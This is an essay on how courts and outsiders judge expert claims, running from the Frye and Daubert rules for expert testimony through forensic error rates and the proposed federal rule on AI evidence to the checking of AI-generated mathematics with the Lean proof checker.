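A lawyer can put aside an AI system's draft if she can't tell whether it contains a mistake, but a court has to decide a case even when the science is hard. If a family claims that a drug injured their child and the manufacturer denies it, both sides will bring experts, and a jury with no relevant training has to reach a verdict. Under American law, a judge first decides which experts the jury may hear, and the judge usually has no scientific training either.

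### From Frye to Daubert

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts let specialists decide whether a scientific technique was sound enough to use as evidence. The rule came from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 murder case. James Frye wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed a blood-pressure test for lying, a forerunner of the polygraph. The appeals court in Washington refused because a technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Under this rule, a judge only has to know whether people in the field think the test works.

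The general acceptance rule keeps a sound new technique out of court until the relevant field accepts it. Someone must also decide which field is relevant. If the relevant field for lie detectors is the people who operate them, general acceptance is easy to show.

The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two boys, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, had been born with limb defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea in pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and found none showing that Bendectin causes birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal experiments, chemical similarities between Bendectin and other drugs, and their own unpublished reanalyses of the human data.

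The experts' credentials were little help in choosing between them. The manufacturer's expert had advised the National Center for Health Statistics on birth defects. One of the families' experts, Shanna Swan, had a doctorate in statistics from Berkeley and ran the section of California's health department that determines the causes of birth defects.

The Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court's Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony* explains that all nine justices agreed that the Federal Rules of Evidence had superseded the Frye test. Seven of them also said that judges must instead make sure that expert testimony is reliable and that it "fits" the case, meaning that it helps to answer the question the jury has to decide. The Court suggested several factors for judging reliability and said that none was decisive.

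Testability comes from the philosophy of science, particularly from Karl Popper, who held that evidence must be capable of showing a scientific claim to be false. "Bendectin causes limb defects" passes, because researchers can compare the children of women who did and didn't take the drug. A claim that the drug harms only rare pregnancies that no study could identify would fail. The judge should also ask whether anyone has tested the claim.

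Peer review matters because it gives other specialists a chance to find mistakes. The Court treated it as a modest sign of quality, since some good work is too new or too narrow to interest a journal. Poor work can also pass peer review, as did the paper on AZT that appeared after Mbeki's speech.

An error rate is how often a technique gives the wrong answer, and a technique has at least two, one for false positives and one for false negatives. A fingerprint examiner who always declares a match will never miss a guilty person but will accuse every innocent one. The Court linked error rates to standards for using a technique, such as a written rule on how much of a print must be legible, because a rate measured under one procedure is weak evidence of the rate under a looser one.

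Daubert made general acceptance, which had been the entire Frye test, one factor among several. A judge may still be suspicious of a technique that has been around for years but attracted little support.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by one other justice, thought the Court should have stopped after disposing of Frye. He wrote that he was "at a loss" to know what falsifiability meant, and suspected that some trial judges would be too. He did not think the rules gave judges the duty or authority to become amateur scientists.

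### The boys' case goes back

The case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in California, where Judge Alex Kozinski wrote the opinion in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1995), the court ruled on the testimony itself instead of returning the case to the trial judge. Kozinski observed that he now had to settle disputes among respected scientists about their own subject, and wrote that he and his colleagues would "take a deep breath and proceed with this heady task".

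He found little sign that anybody could test the work of the families' experts, because they had not properly explained their methods. The court had "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability". Without knowing the methods, nobody could estimate their error rates. None of the experts had published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal, although the litigation had gone on for more than a decade. As for general acceptance, every published study had concluded that the drug did not cause birth defects.

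Kozinski added that judges should also ask whether an expert's opinion grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit, or whether she formed it in order to testify. This test resembles Goldman's advice to look at an expert's interests, and a judge can apply it without knowing embryology.

The families finally lost on fit. Under California law, they had to show that Bendectin more probably than not caused the boys' defects. Some children have such defects anyway, so it wasn't enough that the drug raised the risk. Suppose that 10 children in 10,000 have a defect without the drug and 15 in 10,000 with it. Among the 15, the drug accounts for only five, so the chance that it caused any particular child's defect is one in three. In general, if the drug multiplies the risk by R,

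probability that the drug caused a given defect = (R − 1) ÷ R

and this exceeds one half only if R is greater than two. The formula is a simplification, because it assumes that the drug prevents no defects and that the child is typical of those in the study. But none of the families' epidemiologists said that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. One other expert was willing to say that it had caused these boys' defects, and he didn't explain how he knew.

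Kozinski's answer still looks right, since the US Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013 for nausea in pregnancy. He reached that answer mostly by looking at the experts' conduct, such as where they had published and why they had done the work. His argument about doubling concerned the science, but it required only the experts' own claims and some arithmetic.

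### Joiner, Kumho Tire and Rule 702

Two further cases settled how much freedom trial judges have. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs in the equipment he had worked on. He had also smoked. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice injected with massive doses of PCBs developed a different kind of tumour. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony. A judge may find the gap between the data and an expert's conclusion too large, and need not accept that they are connected just because the expert says so.

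The Court also held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only when the trial judge has abused his discretion. Two judges may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same studies, and both rulings may stand. This deference is reasonable for facts specific to one case, but whether PCBs cause lung cancer doesn't depend on the case.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who aren't scientists. After a tyre blew out on a minivan and a passenger died, an experienced tyre analyst looked at the tyre, felt it, and concluded that it was defective. The Court accepted that people can learn a lot about tyres in this way. But this analyst couldn't say whether the tyre had done more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000, even though he said he could rule out misuse from subtle signs in the rubber. The justices said that an expert in court must be as rigorous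 as experts in the same field are outside it.

Kumho is how the law deals with tacit knowledge. An expert may rely on a skill that she can't fully put into words, but official guidance from 2000 says that she must explain how her experience led to her conclusion and why that experience is a sufficient basis for it. A good baker might fail this test, but a judge who can't feel the dough needs some explanation to tell whether she has a skill or just a habit.

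Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also stated that the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recalls that many courts had been treating the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. This left the screening of experts to the people in court with the least training.

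### How well judges do it

Rehnquist's suspicion was well founded. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Most thought the Daubert factors useful, and most could explain peer review and general acceptance, the two factors that depend on what other scientists do. Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates.

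A judge who can't define a term in an interview may still be able to spot a bad study. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested judges' ability to spot bad studies in an experiment published in 2000. Judges in Florida read about a hostile-workplace lawsuit in which a psychologist wanted to describe her own experiment. Some read a version in which the experiment was sound, while others read one in which it had no control group, mixed up two possible causes, or was run by someone who knew what result the researchers expected. Neither the flaws nor publication in a peer-reviewed journal made any real difference to whether the judges would let the jury hear about the experiment.

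The judges in this experiment had no opposing lawyer to point out the missing control group, as they probably would in a real case. But lawyers also allege flaws that don't exist, and a judge who can't see a real flaw unaided may have trouble telling which allegations are true.

Changing the rule from Frye to Daubert may matter less than lawyers think. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005), Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon studied how often defendants moved lawsuits from state to federal court, which many can do if the parties come from different states. Federal courts all use Daubert, while some states kept Frye. If Daubert kept out more of the plaintiffs' experts, defendants in Frye states should have moved their cases more often. Cheng and Yoon compared New York, which kept Frye, with neighbouring Connecticut, which adopted Daubert in 1997, and then looked at other states. They found no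 sign that a state's standard affected how often defendants moved their cases.

This evidence is indirect because it shows what defendants' lawyers expected, and they may have had stronger reasons for preferring one court to another. Cheng and Yoon suggest that Daubert may have made judges everywhere more alert to bad science, whichever test they officially applied. The study can't show whether judges excluded the right experts.

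### Fingerprints, hair and bite marks

Forensic science offers a better check, because researchers can sometimes measure how often the experts are wrong. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods in which an examiner decides whether two samples come from the same source. Most had been in use for decades, and judges had let juries hear evidence based on them both before and after Daubert.

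PCAST looked for what it called black-box studies. In these studies, researchers who know the true source of each sample give examiners many pairs of samples and count the mistakes. The researchers don't have to understand how an examiner reaches her decision, just as Goldman's novice doesn't have to understand how someone predicts an eclipse.

PCAST found DNA analysis valid for samples from one or two people. It also found fingerprint comparison valid, but less accurate than jurors were likely to think. In one large study, examiners wrongly declared a match in about one in 600 comparisons of prints from different people, and in another study they did so in about one in 24. Allowing for chance, PCAST said the true rates could be as high as one in 306 and one in 18. It found only one properly designed study of whether examiners can match a bullet to a gun, which wasn't enough to establish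 that the method is valid. Bite-mark examiners couldn't even agree reliably on whether an injury was a human bite. When the FBI used DNA to check 80 hair comparisons in which its examiners had seen a match under the microscope, nine of the pairs came from different people.

Judges could have used the Daubert factors to ask for these error rates all along, but they mostly relied on the methods' long use, earlier rulings and the examiners' experience. Kozinski had exempted fingerprint analysis and similar fields from his test about research done for litigation, because those fields exist to serve police work. The exemption was fair to the examiners, but it removed one of the few warning signs that a judge could see without understanding the method.

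Experience was a poor guide here, although Collins and Evans think it is the best outward sign of expertise. A surgeon finds out when a patient dies, but an examiner who wrongly matches a hair may never learn of the mistake, because the jury convicts and the case closes. Thirty years of such work can make an examiner more confident without making her more accurate. PCAST therefore refused to accept experience, or agreement among practitioners, as a substitute for testing.

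One federal judge, Louis Pollak in Philadelphia, did try to apply the factors strictly. In January 2002, he ruled that fingerprint examiners could point out similarities between prints but not tell a jury that two prints came from the same person. He changed his mind in March after hearing more evidence. PCAST's later findings support both his January view that nobody had properly measured the error rate and his March view that examiners have a real skill. Neither ruling gave jurors an expected error rate, the information they most needed.

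### Can a non-expert choose rationally?

The philosopher and lawyer Scott Brewer thinks the difficulty goes deeper than poor training. In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), he starts from the idea that a court owes people a reasoned decision before it takes away their money or freedom. If scientists disagree and the verdict depends on who is right, the judge or jury needs a good reason to believe one of them.

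Brewer considers the reasons non-experts might have for believing one scientist over another. They lack the expertise to assess the science itself. They can look for contradictions, but a competent expert seldom contradicts herself, and a consistent one may still be wrong. An expert's manner on the stand is easy to coach. Credentials are often about equal, as they were in Daubert, and a non-expert may not know what a particular credential is worth. Brewer concludes that a non-expert's choice between rival scientists is often arbitrary, even when it is correct. He proposes giving the decision to people with both scientific training and legal authority.

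The obvious reply is Goldman's list of evidence, which a court can use better than a patient can. Lawyers can make an expert disclose what she earns from testifying and confront her with her sworn testimony from earlier cases. The burden of proof also helps, because the side offering a method loses if the judge can't tell whether it's reliable. This isn't arbitrary, since everyone knows beforehand who bears the risk of ignorance, but it doesn't establish whether the drug caused the defect.

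Beecher-Monas, writing in the *New York University Law Review*, calls Daubert a major paradigm shift in how courts approach scientific evidence. She is more hopeful than Brewer and thinks judges can learn enough about how scientists argue to assess an expert's reasoning without becoming scientists. The Florida experiment suggests that most judges had not yet learned to do this.

Brewer seems right about close disputes between able scientists, but many disputes in court aren't close. In the Bendectin case, the published studies all agreed, and a judge could see that without understanding any of them. Brewer's remedy would also help less than it might seem, since cases involve evidence from hundreds of fields. A judge who trained as a chemist would be a novice on fingerprints, with at best some referred expertise.

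### Advisers, training and consensus

Federal judges can appoint their own experts. The best-known example comes from the litigation over silicone breast implants. Hundreds of thousands of women made claims, many alleging that the implants had caused diseases of the immune system. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing the combined federal cases, appointed a panel of four scientists from different specialties. They reported in 1998 finding no good evidence that the implants caused these diseases. The Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion a year later.

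The panel probably gave the courts a better answer than a contest between hired experts would have. But it was slow, and one manufacturer, Dow Corning, had gone bankrupt in 1995. Few cases are large enough to justify so much work. In a survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of federal judges said they had ever appointed an expert. Many judges think presenting evidence is the parties' job. Jurors may also defer to an expert the judge has chosen, so a poor choice could do more damage than a poor witness for one side.

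Training judges is a cheaper option, and the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, publishes a reference manual on scientific evidence and runs courses. A short course can't make a judge fluent in epidemiology, since interactional expertise takes years of talking with specialists. But it could teach a judge to look for a control group, which would help in medicine, psychology and forensic science. The journal trials with statistical reviewers also suggest that knowledge of methods helps in judging specialist work, although those reviewers had much more training than a judge gets in a week.

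Cheng has since argued, in *The Consensus Rule* (2022), that Daubert requires judges and juries to answer questions they can't competently answer, such as whether a method is reliable. He proposes that they ask instead what the relevant community of experts believes. A witness would report the state of opinion in her field rather than argue for her own view, and the jury would follow the prevailing view.

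Cheng's rule resembles Frye but goes further. Under Frye, the court decided whether a technique was respectable enough for the jury to hear about, and jurors could then believe whichever expert they liked. Cheng would have jurors defer to the field on the substance. The Bendectin case would have been simple under his rule. Someone fluent in a field's language would also be a useful witness, even if she couldn't do the work, because she would know what its members think.

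Finding out what specialists think is sometimes hard. Physicists stopped believing Weber's claims about gravitational waves years before this was apparent from the journals. In many lawsuits, specialists have no shared view because nobody outside the case has studied the question, such as whether a particular tyre was defective. And where a field is evenly split, as urologists and radiation oncologists have been over some patients, the rule gives no answer, though the jury would at least learn that the field has no agreed answer.

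The hardest objection to Cheng's rule, which also applied to Frye, is that somebody must first decide whose opinion counts, and a judge may be no better at this than at science. Forensic dentists generally accepted bite-mark evidence, so a court that asked them would have admitted it, but a court that asked statisticians would have excluded it. Still, it is usually easier to tell which people have studied a question than to tell which of them is right.

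### When no expert takes the stand

Rule 702 applies to witnesses. A police officer can put a photograph into facial-recognition software and report the match without knowing how the software works, and no expert has to appear. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, worries about this kind of witness, who merely "pressed the button".

Courts already apply Daubert to AI when an expert relies on it. Papers for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describe two such cases. In a patent dispute in Delaware, a damages expert used two software tools that scored patents. He couldn't explain how one calculated its scores. He understood the other, but he gave all its inputs equal weight without explaining how they related to a patent's value. The court found his use of both tools unreliable and excluded his testimony. In a New York dispute over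 a trust, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The court tried Copilot and got a different figure each time from the same prompt. When the court asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, Copilot replied that experts should always verify them.

Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, concludes from these cases that judges apply Daubert quite well to AI. The cases do show that a judge can catch an expert who doesn't understand his tool or can't justify how he used it. But both experts left obvious gaps in their explanations. A judge would find it much harder to assess a tool whose expert had a plausible answer to every question.

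Proposed Rule 707 would cover "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness, where Rule 702 would apply if a witness had said the same thing. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI diagnostic report offered to prove that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and published it in August 2025. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* includes the text.

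More than 70 written comments followed. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules already deal with sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation feared in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. Lawyers could read a rule that says when AI evidence may come in without an expert as encouragement to leave the expert out. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her argument is stronger, since a rule that adds conditions to something already possible is unlikely to make it easier.

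Other critics accepted the rule's aim but disliked its drafting. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026, one critic objected to borrowing "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for models and algorithms. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, criticized the draft for not addressing flaws in training data. The committee responded to the objection about vocabulary by saying that separate standards would subject the same AI system to one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

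Commentators also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Some wanted to wait and see how AI develops, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule on the ground that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

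The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and would require a party to notify the other side that it will use such evidence. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

Under a draft note, judges should consider whether a system's training data represent the people involved in the case, and whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances. They should also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it, and whether the other side can get access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, though good validation studies can justify admitting it.

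That exception may matter more than the rule, because even the developers of large AI models can't fully explain how they reach particular answers. A court applying it would treat an AI system much as PCAST treated fingerprint examiners, by ignoring how it works and counting its mistakes. This seems sensible, and the forensic cases suggest that requiring an explanation does little to prevent errors, since hair examiners could always explain why two hairs looked alike, even when they were wrong. But an error rate is good evidence only about the system and the kind of question that researchers tested, and the developer may have since replaced that system.

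Even a well-tested system can be wrong in a particular case, and a lawyer can't cross-examine it. In its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court rules, asked the committee to consider whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to question. The draft note suggests that judges warn jurors against assuming that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. The opposing party could also show that the system had given inconsistent answers, as the New York court did with Copilot.

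The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would use a different rule, the rule against hearsay. Courts generally don't let a witness repeat what another person told her, because that person isn't there to answer questions, but there are many exceptions for statements that are likely to be reliable. Bellin proposes treating what an AI system "said" as hearsay too, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply at present, since the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination. Bellin's proposal would at least exclude AI statements by default. But the hearsay exceptions developed around human motives and memory, so someone would have to work out which ones make sense for a language model.

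Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, not deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images passed off as real. For those, the committee has drafted another rule. A party alleging a deepfake must first produce some evidence of it, and the other side must then show that the item is probably genuine. The committee is holding this draft in reserve because, in a recent survey of nearly 1,000 judges (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*), only fifteen said they had dealt with the issue. That figure may be too low, since a judge who was fooled by a deepfake would not have reported it. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a paper questioning whether judges and jurors can tell synthetic media from genuine recordings.

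In May 2026, the committee decided to hear from AI specialists before putting the revised Rule 707 out for comment, and it scheduled a symposium for October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin points out that, for now, no federal rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

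## Expertise as membership in a community, and sources that have none

If the officer said instead that a fingerprint examiner had reached this conclusion, the defence could find out where she trained, hire a rival to check her work and ask her colleagues what they think of her. The defence can do this only because other examiners exist. In Collins's view, expertise belongs mainly to groups of practitioners, and individuals acquire it by joining a group and learning to do, or at least discuss, what its members do.

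Collins models expertise on language. No single speaker decides what English words mean, and someone who came home after forty years alone on an island would sound dated. Physicists' sense of which detector noise is worrying also changes as they argue, and Collins lost track of it after he stopped going to most of their meetings. An AI system is an awkward case for this view because it may know things that no member of a community knows, without belonging to a community itself.

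### What a community gives an outside judge

A person who can't follow a mathematician's argument gets a good deal of help from the existence of other mathematicians. They share standards for what counts as a proof, so he can ask whether a paper meets those standards even if he couldn't apply them himself. The author has rivals, some of whom would make their names by finding a hole in a famous result, and if none has found one in ten years, that is a reason to believe it. She also risks her reputation whenever she announces something. If she is evasive, he can usually ask somebody else.

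AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes how mathematicians maintain expertise as a community. Authors should understand the argument in their paper, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Mathematicians with important results travel to other universities to explain them and answer questions. AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, has nine members, who formed it after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. They chose to be independent of the company and take no payment for the work.

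### Fluent and wrong

Astrologers also have a community, which on Collins's view makes them experts in astrology. They agree on how to draw up a birth chart, they have competing schools and well-known figures, and beginners have plenty of people to ask.

The physicist Shawn Carlson tested astrologers in an experiment that *Nature* published in 1985. Each astrologer received a person's birth chart and three personality profiles, one of which was that person's. The astrologers expected to pick the right profile at least half the time. They picked it about a third of the time, as they would have by guessing.

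Astrologers can tell a skilled colleague from a clumsy one, but they check one another mostly against other astrologers. An astrologer who misreads a chart by the rules of astrology may lose her colleagues' respect, but she probably won't if she reads it correctly and is wrong about the person. The dentists who compared bite marks had much the same problem.

Goldman instead defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people do, has a substantial number of true beliefs about it, and can use them to answer new questions. This definition doesn't require membership in a community, so a hermit could meet it. Astrologers don't meet it, however well they know astrology, unless the subject is what astrologers believe.

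Collins and Evans don't define expertise by truth, because they want to identify experts before a dispute is settled. Losing a scientific dispute also doesn't show that someone was never an expert. Goldman can partly answer this because his truth-based definition is comparative. A chemist who believed in phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, could still have known far more truths about combustion than her neighbours. Goldman is also defining what an expert is, not necessarily giving a method for finding one.

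I would be a mistake to choose between these accounts for every purpose.

 

Goldman explains what makes an expert worth believing, and Collins where to look for one. Membership of a community is good evidence that someone knows the truth if members face consequences for being wrong about the world as well as for breaking the community's rules.

### Ramanujan's letter

In January 1913, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with no degree. It contained about a hundred theorems and almost no proofs. Ramanujan had learned much of his mathematics from an old compilation of results that also omitted most proofs. Other Cambridge mathematicians had already declined to help him. Anyone ranking him by credentials, track record or experience among specialists would have put him near the bottom.

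Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood spent an evening on the letter and judged him by his results. One of them was the endless sum

1 − 5(1/2)³ + 9(1·3 / 2·4)³ − 13(1·3·5 / 2·4·6)³ + … = 2/π

Anyone patient enough to do the arithmetic can see that this sum slowly approaches 0.637. Other mathematicians had already proved some of the results, and Hardy could prove others, though with more effort than he expected. There were a few he could not prove at all. He decided that these were probably true as well, because nobody would have had the imagination to make them up, and because great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill.

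Hardy used the formulas he could check to judge Ramanujan, then used that judgment as evidence for the formulas he couldn't check. This worked only up to a point. Hardy was right about Ramanujan, but he would have been wrong to believe the whole letter, because some of its claims about prime numbers were false. In that part of mathematics, a pattern can hold for every number anyone has tried and later fail.

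Ramanujan is a problem for the view that people can acquire expertise only by joining a community. He had studied some mathematics at college and knew a few Indian mathematicians, but he found most of these results alone. He easily fits Goldman's definition. Yet it took members of a community to recognise his expertise, and after he came to Cambridge in 1914, Hardy began teaching him what other mathematicians meant by a proof.

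### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted four long papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. Unlike Ramanujan, he had a doctorate from Princeton, a post at Kyoto University and a strong record.

The conjecture is about whole numbers a and b that add up to c and have no common factor. Multiply together the different primes that divide a, b or c, using each only once, and call the result d. Usually d is bigger than c. In 3 + 125 = 128, however, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30 and c is more than four times as big. The conjecture limits how often this happens. For any ε greater than zero, however small, only finitely many such sums have

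c > d^(1+ε)

Mochizuki had spent years building a theory with its own vocabulary, and few other mathematicians could follow it. Within three months of his claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a proof has to convince other mathematicians and that convincing them is the claimant's job. This seems too strong as a definition of proof, since an argument can be correct even if nobody else has read it, but it is sensible advice for outsiders deciding when to believe a claim.

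In 2018, two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent several days with Mochizuki in Kyoto. They concluded that a step in the third paper didn't follow and that no small change would repair it. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory, and a small group of mathematicians who had studied it closely took his side. In 2021, a journal he edited published the papers, with other editors handling the decision.

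An outsider could therefore find a peer-reviewed proof, qualified supporters and qualified critics. Many of the supporters had learned the theory from Mochizuki, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the same number of independent verdicts would have been. But critics who hadn't spent years on the theory might have missed something. Someone with a deep new theory would tell critics they hadn't studied it for long enough, but so would someone with a mistaken one.

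Hardy could test Ramanujan's formulas one at a time, but Mochizuki offered one long argument with little that a sceptic could check separately. Scholze and Stix had objected to a particular step, and Mochizuki's reply left most specialists unconvinced. That was a good enough reason for everyone else to withhold belief.

### Does an AI system belong anywhere?

One could argue that a language model belongs to the mathematical community because it has taken in more mathematical papers than any mathematician could read. Collins would disagree, since he thought computers couldn't grow up in a society and therefore couldn't be intelligent. For an outside judge, whether the community's checks apply to the model matters more than where its abilities came from, and those checks apply only partly. Unlike most professors, a model can be questioned by anyone at any hour, but it has no career to lose,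 and the person who prompted it may be unable to defend what it wrote.

Models could also form a community of their own, with any number of rival systems checking one another's work for errors. But systems trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them could be little better evidence than one system's answer, as with Goldman's followers. If only models evaluated models, their standards might also drift away from the truth without anyone noticing, as astrologers' did. Such a community would need some test that doesn't depend on models' evaluations of one another.

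An AI system currently seems to belong to no community in the sense that helps an outsider, so people have to take its results to a human community for examination. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians found that this can take a lot of work.

### Seven hundred papers at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction.

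Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but hardly anyone had read the rest, so this is not the model's error rate. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported three days after the release that examining the papers would probably take months, if not years. One topologist complained that mathematicians now had to check everything or concede that all the conjectures were proved. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, couldn't name a specific flaw in several papers in his area, because they were too vague to count as proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like raw data.

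Rivals are a safeguard only if there are enough of them to read what is published. A mathematician who publishes a bad paper also makes her colleagues less patient with her, which discourages her from publishing ten more. That restraint is much weaker for a system that can produce hundreds of papers.

Even the best-placed readers struggled. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find better approximate answers than known methods give. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Her husband quotes her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and had to ask another OpenAI model to assemble some of its basic claims from different pages. She called the central construction "alien craziness". Hardy had also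 met formulas unlike any he had seen, but he could write to Ramanujan and ask how he got them.

A week before the release, AGMAI had already advised companies, based on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, to publish their prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning, and to pay for the work of understanding results that nobody yet understands. It also asked them to disclose how many problems of similar difficulty their models had tried and failed to solve. An outsider needs that number to use the results as a track record, since a list of successes looks the same whether the model solved most of the problems or one in a hundred. OpenAI did publish figures on its attempts.

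### What a proof checker replaces

Around 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers did. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

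A proof checker verifies every step without tiring, so readers don't have to rely on the author's reputation to judge whether a proof is valid, even if the author is a liar. This helps a great deal when the source has no colleagues or career. Mochizuki's critics and supporters could have settled their argument this way if someone had managed to write his proof in Lean.

Someone still has to make sure that the computer has checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and it denies that

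aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

has any solutions when n is greater than two. A careless author might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers". In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as a meaningful statement, although it would never accept a proof of it.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem was a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but someone who heard only that the paper came "with a Lean proof" would have been misled.

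Johan Commelin, who directs the group that maintains Lean's mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine that human experts have to read the Lean statement to see whether it matches the paper. This is often easy, but not always. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof worked. That is reasonable, since if the list omitted a group, the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. But a working proof wouldn't necessarily expose a definition that was too broad.

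Most statements in Lean rely on definitions in its library, which has more than 700 contributors and which specialists check carefully. A human community's standards are therefore built into the checker's work, and a model that proves theorems in Lean relies on them.

### Who checks the checker?

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can have bugs, and AI has become good at finding them. After a series of bugs were found in August 2026, Lean's developers added more kernels that users can run on the same proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). To pass them all, a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each one. One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it will never accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory contains none. It could still fail because of a bug in the software that runs it, so the developers also made a version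 in a different programming language.

The old problem of judging the judge is milder here, because a mathematician who doubts one kernel can run five. The kernels aren't fully independent, since Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote con-leche under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. The older official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound.

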